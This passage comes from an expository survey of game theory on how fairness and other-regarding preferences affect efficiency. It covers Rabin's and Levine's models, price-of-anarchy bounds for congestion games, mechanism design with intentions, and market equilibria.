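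Groups can also connect otherwise separate games. In *Group fairness equilibria*, Moreno Okuno and Mosiño study two two-player games in which each player cares how the opponent's group treats the player's own group in the other game. In one of their applications, a monopolist gives its product to someone in need, and a consumer from that person's group is then willing to pay a higher price. The efficiency of one game therefore depends on what happens in the other. They also find that no equilibrium with mutual kindness exists when payoffs are very high.

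**Existence.** The price of anarchy is undefined if a game has no equilibrium, and nobody has proved that an equilibrium always exists with Rabin's original kindness function. Rabin also points out that randomised strategies are harder to interpret in psychological games. A player may deliberately randomise, or may choose a single action that others can't predict, and these two cases can differ when payoffs depend on beliefs.

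**Learning.** Smoothness bounds also cover repeated play in which each player's regret, the average shortfall from the payoff of their best single strategy, approaches zero over time. With Rabin's preferences, regret can't be calculated from the players' moves alone, because utility also depends on their beliefs.

Suppose that X is 1/2 and that for 100 evenings player 1 went to the opera while player 2 went to the boxing. Player 1 would have earned 50 more in material payoff by going to the boxing. If player 1 thought that player 2 expected them to miss each other, player 1 would also have given up revenge worth 100 by going, and so has nothing to regret. If player 1 thought that player 2 hoped to meet at the boxing, there was no unkindness to avenge, and player 1 regrets losing 50. Because regret depends on these second-order beliefs, extending the analysis would require a theory of how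 they change during repeated play.

### Why Levine's model is easier to analyse

Levine's model produces an ordinary game with private types, so one can calculate efficiency in the usual way. In the ultimatum game over $10, money is lost only when a responder rejects.

| | Expected total | Ratio to $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish players | $10.00 | 1 |
| Equilibrium that Levine fitted to the data | $8.26 | 1.21 |
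| Equilibrium where everyone demands $7, or everyone demands $8 | $8.00 | 1.25 |
| Observed in the experiments | $8.38 | 1.19 |

One can also prove a bound for linear congestion games in which all players choose at once. Suppose for now that nobody is spiteful, so every weight lies between 0 and 1. We can assume that each road's delay equals the number of people on it. Let x people use a road in equilibrium and y in the optimum.

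1. A player who switches to their optimal route pays at most x + 1 on each road of that route and adds at most 1 to the cost of each of the x people there. Counting the others' costs at a weight of at most 1, this comes to at most 2x + 1.
2. The switch also lowers other people's costs on the roads the player leaves. With weights of zero or more, this can only make switching more attractive, so we can ignore it.
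3. Adding up over players gives at most y(2x + 1) for each road. For whole numbers, this is never more than (7/3)y² + (2/3)x².
4. Summed over all roads, y² is the optimal cost and x² is the equilibrium cost. So C ≤ (7/3)C* + (2/3)C, and C is at most 7 times C*.

The argument holds for any fixed set of types, so it also holds on average over any distribution of types. The result matches the value of 7 that Chen and colleagues' formula gives for a mixture of selfish and fully altruistic players.

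Spite weakens the bound. If some weights can be as low as −w, reducing congestion on the roads a player leaves counts against switching, and the bound becomes 7/(1 − 3w). This is 10 for w = 0.1, and the argument gives no bound once w reaches one third. Levine's spiteful types put a weight of −0.90 on each other, so the argument gives no bound for the population he estimated. Strong spite causes similar trouble with fixed weights, so the obstacle here is spite rather than beliefs.

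Going from particular types to the average also assumes that all players have the same correct beliefs about how types are distributed. Hashidate argues that this is hard to defend for strangers. If players disagree about the distribution, each does what is best on average under their own beliefs, and one can no longer add up their conditions using a single set of probabilities.

Hashidate also considers players who are unsure whether to trust their own estimates. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 4 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A player who puts a weight of one half on the other's payoff gains 1 by cooperating with a cooperator and loses 0.5 by cooperating with a defector, so they cooperate if they think the chance that the other cooperates is at least one third. They would cooperate at an estimate of 40 percent, but defect if doubt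 led them to act as if it were 30 percent. In Hashidate's model, such cooperation survives only if players' confidence in their beliefs is above a threshold. If it collapsed in this example, the total payoff would fall from 8 to 4 without any change in the players' altruism.

Giuseppe De Marco, Maria Romaniello and Alba Roviello study a related problem for psychological games in *Psychological Nash equilibria under ambiguity* (2022). Ambiguity means that people can't attach exact probabilities to what might happen.

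Multiplying all payoffs by the same number changes nothing in Levine's model. This is convenient for proving bounds, but Levine says the linear form would be unsuitable for large stakes. The roads and shared infrastructure that computer scientists often have in mind involve much larger sums than his experiments.

### Should feelings count?

So far, all the ratios have counted only material payoffs. Chen and colleagues do the same because they want to measure the system's performance, which people's perceptions do not change. Rabin, by contrast, thinks welfare should also include the emotional part of utility, so that an exchange counts as worse if someone leaves it unhappy about how they were treated.

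Rabin's example is a grabbing game. Two shoppers find the last two cans of soup, and each can grab both or share. If they do the same thing, they get one can each, worth X. If only one grabs, that person gets both. The total material payoff is always 2X, so the price of anarchy in material payoffs is 1. Both grabbing is a fairness equilibrium for any X, and both sharing is one if X is at most 1/2. He argues that when people fight over a few cans of soup, the bad tempers matter more than the soup.

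| Utility of each player | Both grab | Both share |
|---|---|---|
| Material payoff only | X | X |
| Rabin's utility function | X − 1/4 | X + 3/4 |
| The same function without the added 1 | X + 1/4 | X + 1/4 |

The last row shows that this conclusion depends on the 1 in 1 + own kindness. Leaving out the 1 changes nobody's behaviour, but it makes the two equilibria equally good, because a grabber then gets as much satisfaction from hurting another grabber as a sharer gets from returning a favour. Rabin's reason for the 1, that revenge only partly makes up for being badly treated, is plausible, but testing it would require asking people how they feel, since their choices are the same with or without the 1.

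Utilities that include feelings can be negative, which makes the ratio between the best and worst totals meaningless. When X is 1/4, the total utility from mutual grabbing is zero, and below that it is negative. One could use the difference between the totals instead, but it would not be comparable with existing bounds. With uniform fixed weights, total material payoff and total utility including feelings give the same ratio.

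Rabin also asks whether the rules of a game can guarantee that people part on good terms. His Proposition 6 says they cannot, since every game has a fairness equilibrium in which neither player is kind. The proof runs as follows:

1. Change the players' preferences so that they respond only to unkindness and treat any kindness as zero.
2. By the existence theorem of Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, this new game has an equilibrium.
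3. Nobody is kind in it. A kind player would be giving up material payoff for nothing, and would do better by choosing the materially best option.
4. If nobody is kind, the changed preferences lead to the same choices as the original ones, so this is also a fairness equilibrium of the original game.

Because Rabin's original kindness function can jump, the proof covers only smoothed versions of it.

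The proposition matters for efficiency even if we measure it by material payoffs alone. Goodwill can improve the price of stability, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but we can't rely on it to improve the price of anarchy, because there is always an equilibrium without goodwill. This limit does not hold for sequential reciprocity, where the only equilibrium of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's centipede game can be the outcome with the highest total material payoff.

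In some games, players also feel badly treated in every fairness equilibrium. One example is the prisoner's dilemma with high stakes, where the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. Selfish players would make the same choices, but by Rabin's measure, players who care about fairness are worse off than their material payoffs suggest.

### Designing the rules

Price-of-anarchy analysis takes the rules of a game as given. Economists have made more progress with belief-based preferences in mechanism design, the study of which rules would lead people to a good outcome.

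Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied trade between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of a good. They showed that if participation is voluntary, both act in their own interest and no outside money is available, then in general no rules can ensure that the two trade whenever the buyer values the good more. Bierbrauer and Netzer (2016), in *Mechanism design and intentions*, let people care about each other's intentions. In an earlier version, they show that if everyone's social preferences are common knowledge, the conflict between efficiency, incentives and voluntary participation can always be resolved.

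In Rabin's model, a person's kindness depends on the options she passes up. This makes general bounds difficult to prove, but it can help a designer, who chooses those options. Suppose a seller has to charge a price equal to cost. She has no choice, so her kindness is zero. If the rules also let her charge the buyer's full valuation, and he would pay it, then charging cost leads to the same outcome, but her kindness is now 1/2 and the buyer has a reason to return the favour.

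But the designer has to know how strongly people respond to kindness. Bierbrauer and Netzer show that even when the designer doesn't know this, rules that work for selfish people can still be made to work if they satisfy an additional insurance property. Roughly, if what a person expects to get does not depend on what others do, nobody can treat that person kindly or unkindly, so there is nothing to reciprocate. According to their working paper, the mechanisms that economists usually study can be modified to be robust in this way.

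Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues study trade between two people and redistributive income taxation in *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences* (2016). They find that some standard solutions systematically fail when people have social preferences, while others are robust. Results of this kind typically show that the desired outcome is an equilibrium under the new rules, not that it is the only one, so they are closer to a price of stability than to a price of anarchy. Ernesto Rivera Mora's *Mechanism design with belief-dependent preferences* (2024) continues this line of work.

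### Markets

Economists have also studied the efficiency of whole markets in which people care about others. In *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011) identify exactly when such people behave as if they were selfish. The condition is separability, which roughly means that how a person ranks the things they could buy for themselves does not depend on what others have. Someone who wants a bigger car only because the neighbours have one violates it. If separability holds, market behaviour does not reveal whether people care about others. This generalises Levine's finding that altruists and spiteful people bid like selfish ones in his market game.

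Market outcomes can be inefficient even when people behave as if they were selfish. The First Welfare Theorem, which says that competitive markets with selfish people are efficient, generally fails when people care about others. Dufwenberg and colleagues show that when people care about how consumption possibilities are distributed, a market equilibrium is efficient, given its prices, if and only if no redistribution of income would make some people better off and nobody worse off.

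Voluntary giving can be inefficient even when people are altruistic. In a simple example, ten people have $100 each and one has $50. Everyone's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their money, so an extra dollar adds about 0.01 to a rich person's satisfaction and 0.02 to the poor person's. Each rich person also puts a weight of 0.2 on the poor person's satisfaction. A rich person who gives a dollar alone loses 0.01 and gains only 0.004 from the poor person's benefit, so nobody gives. But if all ten give 10 cents, each loses 0.001 and gains 0.004. A 10-cent tax on each rich person, transferred to the poor person, would therefore make everyone better off, even though nobody would give the money voluntarily.

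These results concern preferences over what people have and could have, not over beliefs. They also depend on buyers in a large market hardly affecting one another. Heidhues and Riedel (2007), in *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?*, find that people with social preferences typically stop behaving as if selfish when there is uncertainty, and that social preferences affect demand and outcomes when there are public goods. Congestion and cost-sharing games resemble the public goods case, since one person's choice directly changes others' payoffs.
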